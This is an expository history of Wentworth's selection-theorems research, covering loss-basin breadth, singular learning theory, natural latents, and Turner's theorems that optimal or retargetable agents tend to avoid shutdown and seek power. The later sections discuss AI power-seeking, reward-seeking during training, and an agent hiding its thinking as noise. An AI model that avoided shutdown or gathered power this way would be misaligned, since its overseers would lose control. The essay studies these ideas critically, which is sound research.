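For example, suppose a network computes a × max(0, bx) + c, where a, b and c are parameters and b is positive. Training on the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 fixes c and the product ab, but not a and b individually, so the solutions form a curve. If the inputs are −1 and −2 instead, max(0, bx) is zero for both and the output is just c. Training then fixes only c, while a and b can vary freely, so the solutions fill a two-dimensional surface. Discarding the information that distinguished the inputs has made the loss flatter, which is the proposed link between compression and breadth.

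Hebbar's own experiments did not support the further claim that training favours such solutions. In networks with about 20 parameters, trained on four examples, the dimension of the surface poorly predicted which solution training found. In later tests, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to reach an unusually flat solution. Hebbar guessed that this was because less flat solutions had become more numerous. That would be a problem for the whole conjecture. Even if training is more likely to reach any given broad basin than any given narrow one, it may usually end up in a narrow one if there are enough of them.

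Spencer Becker-Kahn, another researcher on the programme, pointed out that the mathematics was standard and used almost no facts about neural networks. It would apply to nearly any smooth function, so he doubted that it could explain much about deep learning. It also requires more parameters than data, a condition that often doesn't hold. Hebbar later agreed that the post had not held up well and no longer thought its exact claim was relevant to practical networks.

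In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) considered both the number of flat directions and how sharply the loss curves in the others. Near a perfect fit, the loss is approximately quadratic and the Hessian gives its curvature. They found that each entry of the Hessian compares two of the network's features over the training data. Fewer independent features, or smaller ones, make the basin broader.

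McDougall and colleagues illustrated this with the function θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), whose features are 1, x and cos(x). Suppose every training input is a multiple of 2π. Then cos(x) is always 1, so the features 1 and cos(x) are identical on the training data. Raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount doesn't change the function's outputs on that data, so the loss is flat in that direction. They hoped that separating a network into independent features would also provide the definition of modularity they were looking for.

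The calculation assumes a perfect fit and, in the simple form given, a loss such as squared error. One of its authors was unsure what happens without a perfect fit. Becker-Kahn mainly objected to the word "feature". In the example, the parameters multiply three recognisable quantities, but in a deep network the corresponding entries only describe how the output responds to each parameter. He saw no reason for these to match the features that interpretability researchers look for, such as edge or face detectors.

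*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives another reason why interest faded. One part of the Hessian reflects only how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The part that matters for new cases comes from the gradients of those outputs, which researchers could already study with a standard tool, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel compares the gradients for each pair of examples.

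### Singular learning theory

A commenter on that post replied that singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, had already dealt with breadth more thoroughly. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that different parameter settings give different behaviour. Neural networks violate this assumption because, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a network's parameters can always change in some directions without affecting what it does. Singular learning theory covers such cases, which are called singular, without relying on the Hessian.

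For example, a model with one parameter w might have a loss of either w² or w⁴, both of which have their minimum at zero. The loss w² is below 0.0001 when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, while w⁴ is below it when w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide.

| Loss | Second derivative at the minimum | Width where loss is below 0.0001 | Width where loss is below 0.00000001 | Learning coefficient |
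|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | about 0.43 | about 0.09 | 1/6 |

The Hessian distinguishes w² from w⁴, but not w⁴ from w⁶, since the last two both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum. It also can't measure the width of either basin, because zero curvature would suggest an infinitely broad one. For a loss of w^(2k), the range in which the loss is below ε has width 2ε^(1/(2k)). The exponent, 1/(2k), is the learning coefficient. With many parameters, the volume where the loss is below ε shrinks roughly as ε raised to the learning coefficient, so a smaller coefficient means a broader minimum. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has a coefficient of d/2.

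The learning coefficient also applies where the minimum is not a basin. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂⁶ is zero along two crossing lines, and its learning coefficient is 1/6.

Watanabe's main results are about Bayesian learners, which spread their belief over all parameter settings and shift it as data arrive. After n examples, the belief in a region with average loss L and learning coefficient λ is roughly proportional to

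e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller coefficient is favoured, and its advantage grows with n. Suppose instead that a narrow region with coefficient 1/2 has an average loss 0.001 lower than a broad region with coefficient 1/4. After 1,000 examples, the broad region gains a factor of about 5.6 (1,000^(1/4)) from its breadth and the narrow one gains about 2.7 (e¹) from its fit, so the broad region is ahead by about two to one. After 10,000 examples, the factors are 10 and about 22,000, so the narrow region is far ahead. A learner can therefore start with a simple, broad solution and later switch to a more exact one.

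This is a much more precise account of selection for breadth than the 2022 posts offered, and Wentworth later used the theory himself. But engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, and this local search may never reach the region a Bayesian learner would prefer. Supporters of the theory think its quantities still matter for real training, and cite experiments and mathematics. A critic on LessWrong objected that the theory assumes analytic functions, which are smoother than many real networks, and that an approximation that is harmless elsewhere can be badly wrong near a singularity. The learning coefficient is also a single number, and two solutions can have the same coefficient when only one of them is modular. A theorem about modularity would therefore need a further argument connecting the coefficient to modularity.

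### Modularity and breadth in 2025–2026

Researchers still have no agreed definition of modularity. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* calls defining and measuring it an open problem. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* suggests that dividing a network's wiring into parts may not be enough to make the parts do different jobs, unless the connections between them are extremely sparse. Any theorem about modularity therefore has to specify whether it concerns how a network is wired or what its parts do.

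Some researchers now train networks to be modular. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a network divides into clusters, and uses it as an extra training goal so that people can study each cluster separately. Wentworth wanted modularity to make networks easier to understand, and this method could partly achieve that. It does not explain when modules appear without such a goal, so it offers little help to someone examining a network that somebody else trained.

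Theorists outside the alignment field have come closer to the theorem the 2022 team wanted. By 2025 they had derived conditions on the data under which linear recurrent networks, a simple kind of network with memory, represent different variables in separate modules. Earlier results had required the variables to be statistically independent. The newer ones mainly require that the variables can occur in every combination, even if some combinations are rare. Temperature and humidity, which usually rise together, would qualify if every pairing of the two sometimes occurred. In experiments, the theorists' predictions also held for some nonlinear networks. These results describe which internal structure a class of environments favours, as Wentworth asked, although the networks are far simpler than modern AI systems.

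In 2025 researchers described long channels in the loss landscape where the loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the landscape looks flat, while some of the network's weights grow without limit. A network whose loss seems to have levelled off may therefore not have reached a minimum, broad or otherwise.

The search for a theorem about modularity seems to have lapsed within the selection theorems programme. LessWrong's list of posts on selection theorems runs to January 2026, and the only post with modularity in its title is the team's introduction from April 2022.

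## Wentworth's turn to natural abstractions, 2021–2023

While McDougall, Bushnaq and their colleagues looked for a theorem about modularity, Wentworth worked mostly on abstraction. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page lists posts by him from as early as December 2019, almost two years before he proposed the selection theorems agenda. The page also lists more than thirty posts by various people from 2023, compared with one on selection theorems.

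### Why abstraction came first

In *The Plan*, Wentworth put abstraction ahead of selection theorems because he thought it was the bottleneck for many other questions, including how to recognise an agent inside a trained network. By the end of 2021 he had already spent a couple of years on abstraction. His neglect of selection theorems in early 2022 therefore followed the order of work he had announced.

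Wentworth pointed out to Filan on AXRP that an agent is itself an abstraction. Nothing in physics marks where the agent stops and its environment starts, so a theory of agents has to explain where people get that boundary. Filan replied that "agent" is also a word, and that nobody has to settle the philosophy of language before studying agents. Wentworth accepted that this was possible in principle, since physicists defined force and pressure without a general theory of concepts. But researchers did not seem to be finding an equally clean definition of agency very quickly, and he expected a theory of abstraction to help them find one sooner.

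The problem of specifying goals gave Wentworth a stronger reason to study abstractions. Suppose a woman wants the tree she planted to be healthy. In her model of the world, the tree is a latent variable, which she never observes directly but uses to explain what she sees and touches. An AI that only tried to raise the value of this variable could succeed by making her believe the tree was healthy. She wants the actual tree to be healthy, so a correct statement of her goal has to connect the variable in her head to something in the world. Wentworth called this the Pointers Problem. It affects any selection theorem about goals, because a proof that evolved agents have utility functions would not establish what the inputs to those functions refer to.

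*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes an experiment in which he had run into a similar difficulty. He took equations that biologists had developed to model how *E. coli* finds food, and searched them for a simple Bayesian model of the world. The search was easy to run, but its results were extremely unstable because the definition he used did not pick out a single match. He concluded that the usual definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people rely on when they see the bacterium as an agent. One likely missing constraint was that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to things in its surroundings. To state that constraint precisely, he needed a theory of what those things are.

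Wentworth gave a more general argument in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). Someone in 1940 who wanted to build an amplifier out of solid materials could not have known the right steps, but on almost any route it would have helped to be able to make prototypes quickly and see how they conducted electricity. Wentworth used the term "robust bottlenecks" for problems that come up on almost any route. He looked for them in alignment and thought abstraction was one. As evidence, he cited two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, who had recently arrived at much the same problem from different starting points.

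The argument also explains why his research hardly changed when his goal did. By October 2022 he thought it would probably be better to make an advanced AI corrigible (roughly, willing to accept correction) than to aim it directly at human values. He still needed a theory of abstraction for that, though he said he now cared slightly less about the type signature of human values, which in 2021 he had considered the most important use of selection theorems.

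### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main mathematical result on abstraction at this stage was about what information survives over a long distance. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the world as the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

Suppose the message is a single "yes" or "no", and each player passes on the wrong word 5% of the time. After ten steps the message is right about 67% of the time, and after fifty it is right 50.3% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. But if every player whispers exactly as many words as they heard, the message keeps its length however long the line is.

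In the general argument, information means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Passing a message on can never increase the information it carries about the original, and this information can never fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, which may be zero. Once it is close to the limit, each further step can lose almost nothing. So in the long run, information disappears unless the later steps conserve it almost perfectly.

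Wentworth also proved what perfect conservation requires. If Mₙ is the message after n steps, there must be functions f and g for which

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

and these functions must capture all the information that the two messages contain about the original. He called this a deterministic constraint. In the game, f and g both give the length of the message. Leon Lang later wrote out a careful version for variables with finitely many possible values, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*.

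In a physical system, the "messages" might be the layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the room, or snapshots of a box of gas at successive moments. Collisions between gas molecules amplify any small uncertainty about their positions, so information about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Physicists describe gases by these quantities, or by temperature, density and pressure, which contain the same information. Wentworth believed that most human concepts are likewise summaries that keep only the information relevant at a distance.

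The constraint has to be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Every cut has an independent random error of about 1 millimetre, so no piece exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the errors partly cancel in the average length of all the pieces. The variance of that average grows by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 of a square millimetre, and so on, never exceeding 1. The average therefore typically stays within about a millimetre of the original length, however many rounds there are. If each piece were copied only once, the typical error after 100 copies would be 10 millimetres.

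One reader of the post found the mathematics close to a tautology. On this reading, the theorem shows that the best possible prediction of the original message requires only the probabilities that the latest message implies for it, and that those probabilities eventually settle down. Neither result provides a way to find a quantity such as temperature in an unfamiliar system. The gas example is convincing partly because physicists had already found the conserved quantities. The reader also noted that the theorem fixes what someone wants to predict and moves the source of information further away, whereas Wentworth wanted to summarise one nearby object for predictions about many distant things.

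### The 2022 update

The next step was to turn the theory into working algorithms. In December 2022, Wentworth reported in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that the theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected, but putting it into practice had gone mildly slower. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of the year, but this "basically didn't happen".

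Wentworth said that he and Jeffery Andrade had both tried, without success, to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules and form recognisable moving shapes. He also said that a test on an image-generating neural network, which looked for abstractions in a more limited, "local" sense, had worked quite well. He had not written up either experiment, so other researchers could not check the results or learn from them. The failure is more informative than the success because the Game of Life should be a favourable test. Its rules are fully known, and people can easily see which shapes a good method should find.

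Part of the delay came from other commitments. Wentworth had accepted almost every invitation to conferences and workshops in the first half of the year, which he now considered a mistake, and had spent much of his remaining time training new researchers. He was also short of theory to test. Working out what to try next took him far longer than running an experiment, which took a couple of weeks at most.

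He also revealed a private estimate behind the odds he had published in 2021. His "inside view", based on his sense of the rate of progress, was that the plan would take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. A year later he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, with seven years to go, which would mean finishing in about 2029.

Wentworth acknowledged that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice could mean the theory was losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was too small to worry about yet. His eight-year estimate is hard to test against his results because it came from a gut feeling and had no intermediate milestones. He did not change it after missing the one deadline that involved a product.

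The update never mentions selection theorems. Wentworth instead expected the field to move towards decoding the internal language of neural networks. He gave a 40% chance that most alignment research would converge on this within one or two years.

### Natural latents

During 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell developed a new foundation for the theory. Wentworth wrote that May, in *The Lightcone Theorem*, that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half. But that theorem described only the limit of infinite distance, and it needed a map of which variables directly affect which. The new theory works for finite systems, allows for approximation, and needs only a probability distribution. The two published it as *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later stated it more simply.

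Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once someone knows Λ, learning about X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ without the other, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, a small amount of uncertainty about Λ may remain.

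Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Both regions have the same temperature, and once someone knows it, the motions of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

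#### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and splits the results into two halves of 1,000. The halves are related, since if the first has 700 heads, it is reasonable to expect about 700 in the second. But the bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second half from the first.

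The bias satisfies redundancy only approximately, because each half of the flips gives only an estimate of it, the share of heads. If p is the true bias, the standard error of each estimate is √(p(1 − p)/1,000), which is largest for a fair coin, at about 0.016. The two estimates will therefore nearly always be within a few hundredths of each other. If each half were a single flip, there would be no good natural latent, because one flip is too little data to identify the bias.

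The second half still adds information to the first. Using all 2,000 flips reduces the standard error to about 0.011. This halves the variance of the estimate, which is worth about half a bit of information (a fair coin flip is worth one bit), however long the halves are.

A less detailed variable comes closer to full redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell considered the median of a batch of 1,000 flips, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. They assumed that every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will have the same median. On average, seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so there is about a 6% chance that the bias is too close to one half to predict the other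 batch's median. In that case the uncertainty is about one bit, and otherwise it is almost zero.

Given this figure, their theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

#### What the conditions guarantee

The main theorem is about translating between two people's latent variables. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, each of which satisfies mediation. For example, Alice may think about which way a coin leans, while Bob thinks about how its metal is distributed. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

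The proof that a natural latent is enough starts from Bob's variable, which satisfies mediation and so must carry all the information that the two parts, X₁ and X₂, share. Alice can read her variable from either part, so it belongs to that shared information. Anyone who knows Bob's variable can therefore work out Alice's.

For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. This is allowed because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine her variable. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable into their own, so the two variables contain the same information.

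The guarantee covers only part of what alignment needs. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on which two parts of the world they are predicting. An AI that forecasts the weather far better than people do would not agree with their predictions about weather, though it might about coins. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows that a translation exists but gives no way to find Bob's variable among the billions of numbers in a network. The theory did not yet cover abstractions that involve no uncertainty, such as those of pure mathematics.

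### Selection theorems in the 2023 plan

Wentworth returned to selection theorems in only one paragraph of the plan he published at the end of December 2023. He divided his medium-term work into two "prongs". One, his main focus for several years, was to understand which structures in an environment are natural abstractions. The other was to understand which structures inside a trained or evolved system are the natural units for representing things, and which internal structures appear in many different systems. He wrote that he had previously described that work "in terms of 'selection theorems'" and had thought other people could probably do it in parallel.

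Wentworth's best guess now was that singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture for it and that the people working on the theory were heading in the right direction. He was less sure about the details. He mainly knew that statisticians used the learning coefficient to generalise an older approximation that had never been very good, and he had not worked with the coefficient enough to judge whether it was an improvement.

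Wentworth had expected selection theorems to take him most of the way to his goal. Two years later, other people were doing that work under another name. His planned order of work explains only the start of this change. At the end of 2023, he and Lorell were still testing ideas about abstraction, by then on the image-generating network Stable Diffusion. Abstraction had taken much longer than he planned, and he had come to rely on others for the next stage.

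Wentworth still wanted to answer the question, and he hoped that the work on selection theorems and natural abstractions would meet in a "grand theorem". It would state that certain structures inside a system under selection pressure tend to match the natural abstractions in its environment. Interpretability researchers would then know what to look for. They often treat neurons, or directions in a network's activity, as its basic units because these are easy to measure, and then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thought this happened because they had chosen the units instead of discovering them. With the right units, engineers might find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect the AI to pursue it. By 2023 this had replaced ambitious value learning as the outcome he thought most likely if things went well.

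### Is the hypothesis a claim about selection?

When Filan asked him to state the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth began with the idea that many kinds of agents "under selection pressure" will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The contents of a world model are part of an agent's type signature, so a proof of this part of the hypothesis would be a selection theorem. On this reading, Wentworth had moved to a different part of his original programme.

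The results Wentworth had proved, however, were about the world and about translation between given models. Filan asked which agents were supposed to converge, and Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not explicitly address this yet. He also argued that good performance alone would not produce convergence, because an agent could encrypt everything it perceives, think using the scrambled data, and then decrypt its decisions. It would behave just as well as an agent with ordinary concepts, but its internal activity would look like noise. He therefore expected natural abstractions to come from the breadth and robustness of the solutions that selection finds. He had hoped the same two properties would explain modularity, but researchers had not yet proved what he wanted from either property.

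Wentworth's evidence for convergence was mostly informal. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, although a vast number of categories would fit them. He inferred that people already have a sense of which things are worth naming before they hear the words for them. But people have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, so this does not show that a neural network would divide up the world in the same way. Filan mentioned that networks can memorise random images with random labels, but take longer than they do to learn from real images. This suggests that regular patterns are easier to find, but not that different networks find the same ones.

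Wentworth and Lorell made a more specific argument in their 2025 paper. They proved that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. A system with limited capacity to pass information between its parts should therefore tend to keep the natural latent, because no smaller variable would suffice. The same should tend to be true of a system that has to work with unreliable individual inputs, since the latent contains everything the inputs agree on. They presented these as intuitive expectations. To turn them into a selection theorem, someone would have to show that a real process such as gradient descent puts systems under one of these pressures, and that the systems it produces represent the natural latent as a result.

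## Whether training selects for optimal behaviour, 2021–2026

Most of the theorems Wentworth collected are about optimal agents, or agents that no alternative strategy beats. They describe trained networks only if training produces something close to an optimum. The two main reasons to doubt that it does are that rewarding an agent for something does not guarantee that it will learn to pursue the reward, and that gradient descent may never reach the best solution.

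A group of theorems about power is a good test case. Their lead author, Alex Turner, raised the problem about reward and helped revise the theorems so that they no longer assume optimality.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers had argued that intelligent machines would try to stay switched on and gather resources whatever their goals, because both help with most goals. Others thought this argument attributed human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues expressed part of the dispute mathematically. They presented the work at a machine learning conference in 2021.

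Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy chooses an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises reward over time.

They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

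POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. The factor at the front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can move at once to any of 99 states and stay there has a power of 0.99. Shutdown is a state with no exit, so it leaves the agent with little power.

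The main argument works by swapping rewards. In a simple example, the left path at a fork leads to one resting place, X, and the right path leads to two, Y and Z. If a reward function makes X the best, swapping the rewards of X and Y makes the right path the best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three places, two favour left and four favour right.

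Turner and colleagues extended this to any environment where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. Their main theorem is that agents maximising average reward over an unlimited future end up in the larger set for most ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

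"Most" refers to a count of reward functions, not a probability. Designers do not assign rewards by shuffling them, and a designer who gives the highest reward to being shut down has chosen a reward function from the minority. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

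They also described an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a few that gain a lot from one path can raise that path's power even if most favour the other.

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues noted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expected the main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but left the proof to future work.

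### Reward as a training signal

In 2022 Turner questioned the link between reward and goals in an essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner and Tadepalli (2022) summarise its argument in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does, uses the reward to work out how to change the agent's network. These changes affect how the agent will behave in new situations, but they do not ensure that it will try to maximise reward there.

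For example, suppose a robot gets a point whenever it puts a mug in the sink, and every mug in training is red. Each point makes the movements that led to it more likely. The robot might learn to put mugs in the sink, to put red things in the sink, or to do whatever earns points. All three earn the same score in training, so the score can't show which one the robot has learned. If someone later left a red book on the table, a robot that had learned to put red things in the sink would put the book there too.

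This is a problem for the 2021 theorems because they assume that the agent maximises the reward function the programmers write down. If the robot has learned to collect red things, an optimal policy for the written reward is a poor guide to what it will do with the book. Turner claimed that capable training methods do not *necessarily* produce reward maximisers, which leaves open how often they do.

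### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition they called retargetability. It applies to any procedure that takes settings, such as the rewards used in training, and produces an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A (such as dying), to another, B (such as surviving), if some way of shuffling the settings turns every case where A is more likely into one where B is more likely.

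If n different shuffles do this and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A within every family of settings that are shuffled versions of one another. The proof is again a count, since each setting that favours A yields n that favour B.

In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry or an apple), very different procedures meet the condition.

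| Procedure | Retargetable from death to survival? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | Yes, by swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit | With three different utilities, four of the six arrangements favour survival |
| Choose at random | Yes, trivially, because survival is always more likely | Survives two times in three under any settings |
| Read a number from 1 to 6, and die only if it is 1 | Yes, by exchanging 1 for any other number | Five of the six settings favour survival |
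| Always choose death | No | Dies under every setting |

The theorem applies even to a procedure that picks outcomes at random (second row). Such a procedure has no goals, but it still counts as tending to seek power because more of the outcomes require staying alive. A proof that a training method has this tendency is therefore not evidence that the trained agent wants power.

The revision partly answers Turner's point about reward. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Retargetability requires that programmers who rearranged the rewards would have ended up with an agent that behaves differently in the right way. The trained agent does not have to maximise reward, or even represent it. The robot that collects red things could meet this condition if giving points for plates instead would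 have produced a robot that collects plates.

Whether real training has this property is an empirical question. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. But the theorem requires the change in goals to turn cases that favour A into cases that favour B. A process that always produced the same habits would be like the last row of the table.

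### An example from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli applied the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for AI systems because rewards are rare.

At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If the reward depends only on the first action, a procedure that picks the action with the highest reward is four times as likely to pick another action as to pick "down" when the rewards are shuffled among the actions. The same is true of a simple learner that tries the actions and then repeats the one that seemed best. But if "down" is the only way to survive, an optimal agent whose reward depends on where it ends up will choose "down" for most reward functions, because death rules out nearly every other outcome. Anyone applying the theorem therefore has to know whether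 rewards depend on actions or on their later consequences, since the predictions can be opposite.

Turner and Tadepalli also considered whether the agent leaves the first room over a longer period of 1,000 steps. Far more final screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because the agent can reach new places and collect more combinations of items. An agent that maximises a reward based on the screen it sees at the end therefore leaves the room under most reward functions, and this tendency grows with the ratio of outside screens to inside screens.

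The analysis of trained agents covers rewards that depend on which items the player holds at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room under any of these rewards. Changing the reward therefore cannot redirect it towards other rooms, so the theorem does not predict that it will leave.

A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and learn how to reach a sword. If it still stays in the first room and takes the key, the key must carry more reward than the sword, because otherwise it would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two rewards then makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli thought that Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore thoroughly, would be even easier to redirect, and speculated that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable.

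If they are right, the objection that trained agents are not optimal becomes weaker as training improves, at least for conclusions of this kind. A useful training method can teach many different tasks, which is close to what retargetability requires. But their evidence is a partly informal argument about what the algorithms can learn. They report no experiment that trains agents under many shuffled rewards and counts how many leave the room.

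They also listed cases in which the theorem gives no cause for concern. The AI might be aligned with human interests, its decisions might not be retargetable, or they might be retargetable only over immediate actions, not final outcomes. They did not yet see how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes, which resemble the real world more closely.

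### When training favours seeking reward

If a trained agent pursues reward only sometimes, the next step is to find out when. *Physics of RL*, posted in March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to compare behaviour in which the agent reasons about how to get reward with behaviour that earns high reward without the agent thinking about it.

The hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. With 100 equally common kinds of task, a habit useful in only one of them earns reward in 1% of training, while reasoning about reward could help in all of it. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided training is diverse enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking becoming dominant and failing to do so is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in its initial frequency requires diversity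 to increase by about the same factor.

A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that diverse environments favour reward-seeking only if what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others. If an update that strengthens reward-seeking in coding tasks doesn't change the agent's behaviour in games, training on both gives reward-seeking no advantage. The reader also singled out the model's treatment of how quickly a behaviour can improve. Thinking explicitly about reward may be ineffective at first, but it could lead an agent to explore better strategies and overtake a habit that started out ahead.

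The model supports Turner's view when training is narrow but counts against it when training is broad. An agent that sought reward across many tasks would also be closer to the maximiser in the 2021 theorems. But the model shows only that training on diverse tasks could have this effect. Researchers would have to measure how strongly trained systems pursue their scores, for example by giving them tasks in which the intended result does not earn the highest score.

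Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the training that follows. Language models already have habits from earlier training when they first receive rewards. In Geodesic's toy model, the solution training finds can depend on which strategies the agent happens to explore first, a pattern Geodesic describes as the rich getting richer.

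A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bag holds 999 red balls and one blue ball, and each colour stands for a strategy. A ball is drawn at random and put back, and another of the same colour is added if the strategy succeeds. If both strategies always succeed, the average share of blue stays at one in a thousand however many balls are drawn, because success reinforces whatever the agent already does. If blue always succeeds and red succeeds half the time, blue eventually takes over, but ignoring luck, it takes about 3 million draws for the two colours to become equally common. A theorem about the best strategy would be correct in the long run but wrong about an agent whose training stopped after a million draws.

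This also weakens the case for retargetability. If the habits a model has before reinforcement learning are strong enough, changing the rewards may not change its behaviour much in a training run of realistic length.

### Why the path matters

At the time of the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth still thought that singular learning theory gave the right mental picture of how networks learn. A commenter on the update objected that the standard theory describes Bayesian learners, whereas evolution and gradient descent have to move from one small neighbourhood to the next.

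Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and does nothing useful until all of them are in place. A local search gets no guidance, so it wanders at random until it finds the solution. The commenter estimated that this takes about e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the learning algorithm. If the search can instead learn the parts in chunks, each of which improves performance a little, the time depends mainly on the largest chunk.

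To see the size of the difference, take c = 0.1.

| How the search learns 1,000 parts | Calculation | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | e^100 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 2 chunks of 500 | 2 × e^50 | 10^22 |
| 5 chunks of 200 | 5 × e^20 | 2.4 billion |
| 10 chunks of 100 | 10 × e^10 | 220,000 |
| 20 chunks of 50 | 20 × e^5 | 3,000 |

A computer that had taken a million steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^23 steps, far too few for the first row. A single large chunk can make an otherwise easy solution slow to find. If the search learns 800 of the parts in chunks of 50 but has to find the last 200 together, those 200 take about 485 million steps, while the other 800 take only about 2,400.

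A network can also learn chunks that do not simply add up. In another of the commenter's examples, it learns two separate mechanisms of size 50 and then a connecting piece of size 30, which joins them into a single solution of size 120. With the same constant, this takes about 320 steps, compared with about 160,000 to find the whole solution at once.

The commenter had neither worked out the mathematics properly nor tested it, so the numbers only illustrate the argument. A problem called subset parity is a firmer example. A learner sees strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. A learner who has found all but one of the hidden positions still does no better than chance, because the missing digit can flip any answer. Gradient descent therefore has no partial solution to improve, and according to the commenter,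 the number of steps it takes grows exponentially with the size of the solution.

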